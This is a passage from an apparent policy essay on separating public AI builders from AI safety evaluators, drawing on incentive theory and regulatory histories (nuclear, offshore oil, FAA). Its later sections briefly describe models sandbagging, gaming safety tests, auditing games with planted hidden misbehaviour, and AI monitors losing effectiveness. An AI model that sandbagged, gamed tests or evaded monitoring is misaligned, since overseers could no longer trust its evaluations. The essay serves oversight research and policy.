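For example, suppose each search costs 1 and has a 0.4 probability of success. With two advocates, the one who looks for danger earns a bonus only if the minister withdraws the model. This happens when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A bonus of 1/0.24, or about 4.2, is just enough to make her search worthwhile. The same holds for her opponent, so the government pays an average of 2 for the two searches.

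Now one investigator does both searches and earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. If she makes only one search, she has a 0.4 chance of the bonus. If she makes both, she gets it only when exactly one succeeds, which has a 0.48 chance. The second search adds only 0.08, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.08, or 12.5, to make that search worthwhile for her. The government then pays 6 on average, three times as much as before. If each search succeeds at least half the time, the second doesn't improve her chances, and no bonus is large enough. If she can see the result of her first search before starting the second, no bonus works at any probability, because once she has found something, further evidence can only cancel it.

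*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends this work to contracts that can also reward investigators for the information itself. It still finds that partisan investigators cost less than impartial ones.

The theory supports an evaluator body whose staff are promoted for finding dangers and leave the builder to argue for the benefits. Their reports would present one side of an argument, and ministers and journalists would have to read them that way. The theory also requires a separate decision-maker who wants the right answer. A minister who has already announced the national model is a poor judge between the builder and the evaluator, however hard both of them work.

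Beniers and colleagues also assume that the investigators cannot hide or forge evidence. This is doubtful for AI, where the builder knows much that outsiders do not. An evaluator with late or limited access to a model has to spend more to learn the same amount. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence in *Information Gatekeepers*. When gathering becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less and the other gathers more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicts, with mistakes in about 15 per cent of cases. A separate evaluator with poor model access could therefore leave the minister with evidence mostly from the builder.

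The order of the searches also matters. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, one may lose interest once the other has found something, unless the decision-maker pays extra to keep both searching. It is cheaper to let one go first and set the other's reward according to what the first has found. They compare this to government budgeting, where a spending ministry argues for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. An AI builder could likewise present its evidence of safety first, and the evaluator could then challenge it. However, decisions would take longer, or each side would have less time to search.

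### Evidence from river dams

Some evidence suggests that an opposing agency can change decisions. DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, studied the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses US hydropower dams. As Biber recounts, Congress had told FERC to consider the environment among other things, but FERC had put quick approval first. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring FERC to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. FERC then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

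These agencies send FERC several specific recommendations for each dam, and FERC considers each recommendation in two stages. In *Testing Theories of Agency Behavior*, Moore, Maclin and Kershner (2001) analysed 933 recommendations for 72 dam projects, about thirteen each.

It is less clear how much of the change came from persuasion. DeShazo and Freeman left the possible effect of lawsuits out of their analysis. In *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, Kosnik examined nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints influenced FERC's decisions far more than anything else. Wildlife agencies may have had an effect largely because the law obliged FERC to listen to them. Biber adds that agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other openly and may stop commenting if they expect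 to be ignored.

He describes a stronger arrangement in which the second agency can impose a minimum standard. Under the Endangered Species Act, for instance, the wildlife service checks that other agencies' projects do not threaten a species with extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce the rules. Protecting the species takes priority until the minimum is met, and then the project can go ahead. This works better than advice but leads to a lot of litigation.

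Dams are an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI. An AI evaluator usually sees only what the builder allows, whereas a wildlife biologist can count the fish in a river without much help from the company that owns the dam.

### Where bias can enter an AI evaluation

A tester who wants the model to do well can slightly bias every step of an evaluation. The first step is choosing which tests to run, since there isn't time to run them all. A body that builds the model will tend to pick tests its engineers already use. This is convenient and looks rigorous, but the engineers have spent months improving the model on those tests. A ministry may also test its language model thoroughly in the national language but hardly at all in English, where the safeguards could be weaker. The report could then be too favourable even if every test were sound.

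A shared mandate can also affect how hard testers try to draw out what a model can do. A model that fails at a task when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more attempts. If a method for getting past the safeguards works 2 per cent of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably see nothing, while one who tries it a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Even thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent, and it takes about three hundred to lower that upper limit to 1 per cent.

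Drawing out abilities is the part of testing that the multitask model describes best. It is expensive, it uses staff and computers that the builder also wants, and outsiders can barely tell when a team has done too little of it. It is also the part where researchers could most easily check the theory. They could plant weaknesses in a model, give it to two equally skilled and equally funded teams, one inside the builder body and one outside, and count how many each team finds. No such comparison of government testers seems to exist, so the size of this bias is unknown. It could be small, because many testers take pride in breaking things, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without any reward for it.

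Then somebody must compare the result with a threshold. A rule might require stronger safeguards for a model that gives usable help with more than 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If the result is 11 per cent, a team with a launch to protect will find it easy to argue about the word "usable", and its arguments may well be good. It would be much less likely to raise them if the result were 9 per cent. There would be less to argue about if the team had fixed both the number and the definition before the test. But the number can be lenient from the start if the officials who choose it resemble the official who accepts a 20 per cent risk.

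The builder decides when evaluators get the model, which gives it influence over them even if they work in another ministry. If they get it early, they test a version that will change before the launch, and if they get it late, the minister has already announced the launch date. The builder can also weaken testing by repeating tests. It's reasonable to repeat a test after a surprising result, but bad results will surprise a builder more often than good ones, so it will tend to repeat the tests that went badly. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a noisy test. If the team can run the test up to three times and stop at the first pass, the model's chance of passing rises to 66 per cent.

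At the last stage, publication, a summary can leave out the worst result or put it after twenty pages of good ones. In theory, readers can protect themselves. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a sophisticated decision-maker knows what the people supplying information want and draws conclusions from what they leave out. A parliament that thought this way would treat a missing chapter on biological weapons as bad news. But evaluators have honest reasons to keep such a chapter secret, because it might help someone make a weapon. As long as some chapters are missing for that reason, a minister can withhold an embarrassing one and parliament will find it hard to tell the difference.

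## What happened to agencies that both promoted and policed a technology

Nobody has measured how much a shared mandate weakens the testing of AI, so people who want separation usually argue from older technologies. They cite the US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and licensed nuclear reactors; Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which sat inside the industry ministry; and the US Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies and inspected their rigs. Governments abolished all three. Removing the duty to promote an industry may not be enough, however. Congress took that duty away from the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996, and the agency later approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

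### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest precedent for a single government body that both builds advanced AI and tests its safety. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run the country's nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the commission two more jobs, encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The AEC developed reactors, paid for research and helped utilities to build power stations. It also decided whether those stations were safe enough to license.

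The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried a partial separation in 1961. It took the regulatory staff away from the general manager, who ran the development programmes, and put them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. But the division developing new reactors kept the money for safety research. Its head, Milton Shaw, cared more about the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, than about the experiments the regulators wanted on ordinary reactors. The licensing staff therefore had to judge emergency cooling systems without some of the tests they had asked for. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the cooling rules.

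After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress wanted one agency to research every source of energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was poorly suited to that because it was devoted to atomic energy. For this reason, and not because of an accident, Congress abolished the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* and created two successors. Both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over most of the AEC's other work.

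Congress separated the two jobs and required adequate technical resources for each. It gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, which dealt with the weakness of the 1961 arrangement. Other federal agencies had to supply research when the NRC asked and paid for it. This was a sensible compromise, because many of the experts still worked in the laboratories of the body that promoted nuclear power.

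In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC had inherited its regulatory staff from the AEC, along with their rules and habits.

Other critics have the opposite complaint. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer, argues that a regulator guarantees stagnation if it has the final say and no duty except safety, citing the United States, France and Japan as proof. The timing only partly supports him. American utilities began cancelling reactors in 1974, before the NRC opened, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. France made its regulator independent in 2006, when it already had about as much nuclear power as it could use. Still, his complaint has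 influenced policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. A month later he dismissed a commissioner without giving a cause.

### What Article 8 separates

Twenty years after the American split, separation became a rule of international law. Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which governments adopted in 1994 through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), requires each member state to set up a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The state must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's work and that of any organisation "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

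The Convention on Nuclear Safety defines a regulatory body as one with the legal power to grant licences and to regulate nuclear plants from siting to decommissioning. Article 8 requires "effective separation" between the work of this body and that of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The rule therefore applies to electricity companies, including state-owned ones, as well as energy ministries. But the article doesn't require a separate ministry or a protected term of office for the regulator's head, and the drafters left "effective" undefined. Operators may still test their own plants, and Article 9 makes the licence holder primarily responsible for safety. The convention covers only civil power plants on land. States enforce it by reporting to one another and answering questions at review meetings.

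### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan had already joined the convention when it set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001. It put NISA inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and attached it to the ministry's energy agency. In 2007, foreign reviewers from the IAEA found NISA effectively independent of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

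On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. An investigative commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power there, but NISA had not made the company act. The commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. It also thought that NISA's staff knew too little and relied on the companies for expertise. Utilities disclosed in 2011 that NISA officials had asked them to fill public meetings about nuclear power with supporters.

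NISA's place in the ministry cannot fully explain what went wrong, because Japan also had a safety body outside the ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and was supposed to double-check the regulators' work. According to the parliamentary inquiry, the commission decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power, then asked the electricity companies to write the justification. The inquiry warned that renaming institutions and replacing people would not be enough to fix the problem.

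In August 2011 the government planned to merge the two bodies and place the result under the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further, and in September 2012 it created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission that is attached to the Environment Ministry but makes its own decisions. New rules restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Parliament also gave the authority the power, which NISA had lacked, to make old reactors meet new standards. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the new standards. The separation loosened in one respect in 2023, when parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating life into a law that the industry ministry administers.

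### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil and gas companies, regulated their drilling, and collected the money they owed for oil and gas from federal land and water. On 20 April 2010, Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven people died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had decided to break up the agency. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he did so because he thought its missions conflicted.

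Ample evidence showed that the MMS had been too close to the industry. A co-chairman of the national commission on the spill called the agency "certainly outgunned and possibly captured". The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in the agency's Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from offshore companies. The MMS began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, and the resulting standard was still voluntary when the rig exploded.

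Three bodies replaced the Minerals Management Service. A revenue office opened in October 2010, and a year later one bureau took over leasing and another took over safety. All three stayed in the Interior Department. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill had wanted a more independent safety authority, whose director would serve a fixed term.

### Carrigan's objection

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public administration at George Washington University, disputes the idea that competing mandates caused the MMS's failure. He first tested whether agencies with mixed jobs do worse in general, then examined the history of the MMS.

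For the general test, Carrigan used grades that the White House Office of Management and Budget gave nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. In the doctoral thesis behind the book (Carrigan 2012), he took only the part of each grade that measured results. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, with bigger programmes counting for more. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

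| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does another job | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored 24 per cent lower than the pure regulators. They scored 9 points below all other agencies taken together, though with so few agencies the true gap could be from about 2 to 16 points. The gap hardly changed when Carrigan allowed for funding and political leanings, or for differences between departments.

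This much supports separation. But Carrigan found that the mixed agencies did about as badly at their other jobs (48.2) as at regulating (49.0). That doesn't fit the usual account of these disasters, in which regulation suffers because the agency puts its effort into promotion. The multitask model also predicts that pattern when promotion is easier to measure. Confusion about goals explained part of the gap between mixed agencies and others, but a significant difference remained after he allowed for it.

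The grades measure whether programmes met their targets, which is different from whether they prevented disasters. The executive branch was also rating its own programmes, as a review for the Cato Institute points out. More seriously, politicians don't combine jobs at random. If they combine the jobs that need the most coordination, the resulting agencies will have harder work and may score badly under any arrangement. Splitting them could then worsen their performance, and comparing different agencies at one point in time cannot rule this out.

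According to Carrigan's history of the MMS, two agencies shared the offshore work before 1982. They duplicated some tasks, neglected others and fought over jurisdiction. Oil companies took oil without reporting it, and the government lost several hundred million dollars a year in revenue. Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS to fix these problems. He put leasing and safety together to coordinate them, and kept revenue collection separate.

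Carrigan found little sign that MMS inspectors went easy on companies because more oil meant more revenue, as critics had argued. In 2008, 69 per cent of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and only 5 per cent in Colorado, where most of its accountants were based. The offshore staff did not pass corrected production figures to the people who checked payments. Critics also objected that Congress let the agency keep some of its income, but that money came from rent on leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance, so the agency earned nothing from lax inspection of working rigs.

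The MMS did handle leasing and safety side by side, and Carrigan accepts that the two could conflict, but he blames politicians and voters for how the agency resolved that conflict. In 1995 Congress offered companies royalty relief to encourage deepwater drilling, and in 2006 it ordered the MMS to offer more than eight million acres for lease within a year. Agency staff testified at 35 non-budget congressional hearings from 1998 to 2009, and none dealt with regulation. *Why Agencies Fail*, an essay on a Middlebury College website, similarly argues that the MMS approved permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

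Carrigan is convincing about revenue but less so about leasing. Political pressure and a dual mandate can work together, because an official whose job includes leasing can easily satisfy a Congress that wants more drilling, while one who only inspects rigs would have to neglect her main duty to do so. Carrigan grants that a split can help if it shields officials from pressure, but he doubts that a separate regulator would have acted very differently when the president, Congress and much of the public wanted more oil.

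In a later paper, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. By that finding, funding a national AI developer and testing its models is a bad combination of jobs for one ministry. The problem is milder if the ministry funds a developer but tests only foreign models.

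### Aviation without a duty to promote

From 1958 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, and critics blamed the dual mandate. Congress removed most of the promotional language that autumn and made safety the highest priority. The lawmakers who settled the final text said they did not expect the FAA's organisation or work to change. They mainly wanted to address public doubts about a conflict between the two duties.

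Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know enough about the change.

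The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees it had authorised to check the company's work on its behalf. In 2020 investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives reported that the FAA had delegated too much to these employees, and that its managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the authorised employees. However, experts appointed by the transport secretary thought that the approval system was effective and that delegation was a necessary part of it.

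The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself instead of delegating it. Congress had also kept pressing the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law the president signed three weeks before the first crash.

The FAA's failure was partly ignorance, but it also knowingly accepted a serious risk. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about fifteen more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. The FAA had no statutory duty to promote aviation when it made this decision.

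The 737 MAX case is a fair test of deleting a promotional duty from a statute. It is much weaker evidence about moving testers to another body, because Congress moved no testers in 1996. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by addressing the FAA's dependence on Boeing more directly. It gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on the agency's behalf and forbade companies to interfere with them.

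### Reading a record made of disasters

People know about NISA and the MMS because of Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon. They seldom hear of an agency that combined two jobs for decades without a catastrophe. Carrigan calls this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

He opens with three crises whose regulators all had a second job: Fukushima, the Gulf oil spill and the financial crisis of 2008, when the Federal Reserve both supervised banks and set monetary policy. These crises are weak evidence that a second job makes regulators fail, because 38 of the 49 agencies in his data that regulate also do something else. If crises struck such regulators at random, all three would have a second job about 47 per cent of the time (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78). This estimate is rough, since one of the three regulators was Japanese and few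 of the 38 agencies promote the industry they police.

It's also hard to tell how much separation itself affected safety, because other reforms came at around the same time. The NRC got a research office, and Japan's new authority got power over old reactors. The American offshore regulators made the safety-management standard compulsory in 2010, a year before they separated leasing from safety. Any of these changes could have improved safety even in a combined agency. Isolating the effect of separation would require finding agencies that split without gaining money or powers, or that gained them without splitting. Carrigan and Poole (2015) add that structure alone does not determine how well a regulator performs, and that combining missions can help an agency share information and avoid duplicated work.

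Separation can also leave a regulator more dependent on the industry. An agency that builds reactors employs people who know how reactors fail. If those people stay with the builder, the new regulator has to hire from companies, borrow experts or trust what companies tell it. But a combined agency can depend on industry too. An employee at the Lake Charles office of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) said that almost all the office's inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected.

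These histories are evidence against some weaker forms of separation, which divide the two jobs formally but leave regulators dependent on the builder for research, arguments or staff. The AEC's regulators had their own director from 1961 but could not choose their own experiments. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the industry ministry but still asked companies to supply justifications for its own decisions. The FAA lost most of its duty to promote aviation but still relied on Boeing.

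### How far reactors and oil rigs resemble AI models

Only the AEC was fully a builder body. NISA's ministry and the MMS promoted industries that private companies ran, so their history is more relevant to a government that wants an AI industry than to one that trains its own model. The MMS also collected more money when companies produced more oil, much as a government that owns shares in an AI developer gains when the developer's models sell. That comparison calls for caution, because Carrigan found little sign that the money influenced inspections.

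All these agencies could refuse permission for something, whether a reactor, a well or an aircraft, but most AI safety institutes have no such power. Article 8 protects only bodies that grant licences, so an AI law that copied its wording would leave out most of these institutes. An AI version would have to protect testing itself. It would also need the article's less well-known requirement for money and staff, because an independent evaluator without them might be able to do little.

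Regulators of oil and nuclear power also had a better chance than AI evaluators of learning from small failures, because worn pipes and minor spills leave physical traces that an inspector can find. Even so, spills in the Gulf were at historically low levels until 2010, which misled people about the risk there. AI evaluators have a shorter record to go on, and the technology changes faster. Engineers can use what they learn about a reactor design for decades, while a finding about a model may be out of date within months. Cutting testers off from the people building the next model would therefore do more harm in AI.

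In that respect the 737 MAX may be the closest precedent, although nobody split an agency over it. Its makers changed the MCAS software substantially during development, and the FAA's engineers missed the extent of the changes despite having legal authority over the aircraft and years to examine it. Whichever ministry employs them, AI testers who receive a model a few weeks before its release and cannot delay it could easily make the same mistake.

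## The case for keeping builders and testers together

The main argument for letting one public body both develop and test AI is that separate testers may know as little about a model as the FAA's engineers knew about the 737 MAX's software. People who train large models learn things that nobody writes down. If a state keeps its testers away from that work, they may be independent but easy to fool.

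### A laboratory as the regulator's brain

Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, made this argument in June 2023, five months before Britain founded its testing institute. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague 2023), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its scientists would develop ways to look inside, test and control advanced models, and would design new kinds of model that are easier to understand. Sentinel would also aim to become the "brain" of a British regulator and, within about five years, of an international one. Blair and Hague compared it both to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. Most people who have designed international institutions for AI give research and inspection to different bodies.

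Their reason was that "regulation is research; research is regulation". A food inspector can look up how much lead a fish may contain because scientists settled the number long ago, but an AI regulator has no such numbers to look up. Researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models, and no theory lets anyone reliably predict what the next model will do. Before a regulator can limit a dangerous ability, somebody has to work out how to measure it. Blair and Hague wanted the people who do this to work close to the newest technology.

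Blair and Hague also thought that public research at the frontier would give ministers "non-conflicting expertise". Without it, they argued, the government's advisory bodies had overlooked both the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the language models themselves until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Most people who understood the technology worked for companies with an interest in what ministers were told. But Blair and Hague paid little attention to the interest a public laboratory might develop in its own models.

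Sentinel would have been only a partial merger. Blair and Hague wanted Britain to set up a regulator "in tandem with Sentinel", and the laboratory to understand the frontier without pushing it further "absent safety improvements". That condition is loose, because the designers of almost any new model can name some way it is safer than the last.

The money would have come from the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Times Higher Education quoted the institute's director, Adrian Smith, as calling the comments about it ill-informed. He agreed that the government needed a trusted technical adviser but thought it already had one.

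### Skills that come from training models

Suppose a model scores badly on a hacking test. An engineer who has trained such models may notice that it keeps losing track of its earlier steps, which an attacker could fix in an afternoon by giving it a notepad. A tester without that experience may record the low score and conclude that the model is harmless. Such inexperience tends to make models look safer than they are.

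Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI testers because they can count centrifuges and measure uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that an inspector of nuclear material need not be as capable as what she inspects, whereas someone verifying an AI model's abilities must be. A model that is better at hacking than the government's testers is probably also better than the engineers who trained it. The engineers' experience helps them notice odd behaviour, but it doesn't make them as capable as the model.

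A separate government evaluator can hire people who have already built frontier models, even without offering them one to build. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that the public could not yet use.

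However, their knowledge goes out of date. A researcher who left a company in 2023 has no first-hand experience of how companies train models in 2026. Blair and Hague suggested a "tour of duty", in which company experts would spend a year in government and senior officials would spend time in the companies. They wanted a code of conduct to stop the visitors from favouring their old employers, but insisted that it not be onerous.

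A public builder and a public evaluator could exchange staff in the same way. This would keep the evaluator up to date but make it somewhat less independent, because a tester who expects to return to the builder has a reason to be lenient. Rules on staff movement can reduce this problem, but the strictest rules would also put off many of the people the evaluator most needs.

### Sharing people and chips

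Blair and Hague worried that Britain would spread its money too thinly, and thought it better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter. DeepMind's budget had been about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google, ten times what the government had set aside for its new AI taskforce. A government review had recommended 3,000 specialised chips for public research. Blair and Hague put that at a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model, and asked for 30,000.

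If work at the frontier requires a minimum budget, dividing the money between a builder and a tester could ruin both. An unequal split could probably avoid this, because testing costs much less than building. The British institute earned its reputation with £100 million of public money. If a country had £300 million to spend and a laboratory needed at least £200 million to do useful work at the frontier, an equal split would give the builder only £150 million, and it would fail. With £200 million for the builder and £100 million for the tester, both could probably do their jobs.

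Computing power is harder to divide because testers need it in bursts. An evaluator might need 1,000 chips for the four weeks before each of three launches a year. If it bought its own, they would sit idle for 40 weeks out of 52. A joint body would let its researchers use them during those weeks. Two separate bodies can get most of this saving by sharing a machine, as universities share a telescope. The chips would also sit idle less if the evaluator tested other developers' models between launches.

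The remaining dispute is over scheduling. The builder most wants the chips in the weeks before a launch, and if it also runs the machine, it can always find an urgent job to put first. The evaluator therefore needs guaranteed priority in those weeks, and the builder will lose some time.

The argument from duplication assumes that building and testing need the same engineers and computers. In the multitask model, this makes g positive, which leads a joint body to neglect testing. The argument from expertise implies that g is negative, so advocates of a merger cannot simply combine the two arguments.

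People are the hardest resource to share. A small country may have forty researchers who could either build or test advanced AI well, and two public bodies would bid against each other for them. Such a country can get help from abroad. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use, and that spring and summer Britain agreed to collaborate with Australia and Germany. But people still have to interpret the software's results, and a small country would still need some people of its own to test models in the national language. If it can find only ten, moving them to a separate body may leave both bodies with too few staff.

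### Fixing a model while it can still change

A builder can correct a fault during training in ways that are no longer practical just before a launch. If testers find three weeks before the launch that a model hides its mistakes, the options may be to retrain it, which could take two months, or to add a filter that catches some of the cases. A minister who has already announced the launch date will probably choose the filter. In a joint laboratory, a tester might have noticed the problem during training, when the engineers could still change what they rewarded the model for.

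Some developers have recently changed course during training. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. (Reinforcement learning is the stage at which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.) An outside tester given a finished model could have recommended such a change only for the next model.

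Testing also continues after launch. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 interviews with experts, describes safety as depending more and more on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Much of the evidence for monitoring and investigation is in the developer's own systems, and it accumulates after a tester with a few weeks of access has left.

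A government could give a separate evaluator some of the same advantages by requiring the builder to hand over unfinished versions at fixed points in training. The evaluator would find problems earlier, but each handover takes time because someone has to prepare the version, move it to the testers and explain what has changed. The evaluator would also see the model only at those points, while the builder's engineers watch it every day.

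Quick correction is risky because a model trained until it passes a particular test may learn to pass the test without becoming any safer. Cotra writes that it is already hard to tell whether companies have taught their models to game the tests of good behaviour. Blair and Hague had a similar concern in 2023, when they wanted Sentinel to keep some evaluations private so that nobody could train future models on them. That would be difficult in a laboratory where the people who write the secret tests work alongside the people who train the models. A joint body can correct faults sooner, but it needs tests that its own builders have never seen to know whether the corrections worked.

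### When testing is capability work

Building and testing advanced AI involve much of the same work. A tester who draws out a model's full abilities, for instance by giving it extra tools, ends up with a more capable system than the one the developer delivered. If she publishes her method, others can use it too.

Testers also have to train models. Some models may deliberately do worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team deliberately produces models with hidden misbehavior and another team tries to detect it.

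Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, makes building and testing even harder to separate. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a tester who wants to know how dangerous the model would be if stolen has to fine-tune it first. If she succeeds, a public safety body will have made a more dangerous model than the original.

Evaluators also develop safeguards. The AI Security Institute says its work includes developing and testing ways to reduce risk. If it designs a filter and a company adopts it, the institute will be testing its own filter when the company submits its next model. This is a small conflict of interest of the kind that separation should prevent, and it arises even with no government body building advanced AI.

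Forbidding evaluators to train models would remove these overlaps, but it would also stop them from studying the worst cases. A limit on computing power is more promising. For instance, an evaluator might be allowed to train models with at most a hundredth of the computing power used for the leading ones. That would be easy to check and would keep the evaluator from becoming a rival developer. But it would not restrict fine-tuning, which needs very little computing power and can produce the evaluator's most dangerous models.

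The boundary makes more sense if it depends on who benefits from a model's success. The reason to separate the two jobs is that testers may have something to lose if a model does badly, and knowing how to train a model is harmless in itself. An evaluator could therefore train, alter and break any model it liked, as long as it never supplied one for use and nobody's budget or promotion depended on a model doing well. People who designed a safeguard would let someone else grade it.

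Under this rule, Sentinel could build prototypes of models that are easier to understand, but it would have to give up a prototype as soon as a minister wanted to use it in hospitals. This is probably the best available place to draw the line, though researchers who have spent four years on a prototype will be attached to it long before a minister takes an interest.

### What an outsider gets to see

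In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let the British government test their models before release. According to TIME, they promised "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and other governments would then have asked for them too. The officials dropped the request when it turned out they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

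They still worried that companies could watch the tests on their own computers and adjust the models to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and to let individual testers stay anonymous. British access remains voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that companies can withdraw it at any time and that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company declines.

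This story is a weaker argument for merging public bodies than it may seem, because the companies were private and mostly foreign. A government that owns the builder can order it to share its files. Blair and Hague wanted companies to promise Sentinel the code and details of their models, and thought this access could become a legal requirement. A law that can require this of a private company like OpenAI can also require it of a national laboratory.

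Even with a legal right to see everything, an evaluator has to know what to ask for, while a tester at the next desk may hear that last night's training run did something strange. Moving a model to a second site also creates another place where it could be stolen or something else could go wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) mentions a recent incident during the British institute's own testing as one of several showing that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend.

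Inside knowledge may also become more valuable. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor and colleagues report from their tests of unreleased models that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. If people can learn less from a model's behaviour, they will have to rely more on knowing how it was trained, which its builder knows best.

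Yet the researchers who found this trend worked for a government evaluator that does not sell or launch frontier models, so they were free to publish a discouraging result about the whole industry. A laboratory with its own launch to protect might have noticed the trend sooner but been slower to announce it.

### Testers inside the builder who report elsewhere

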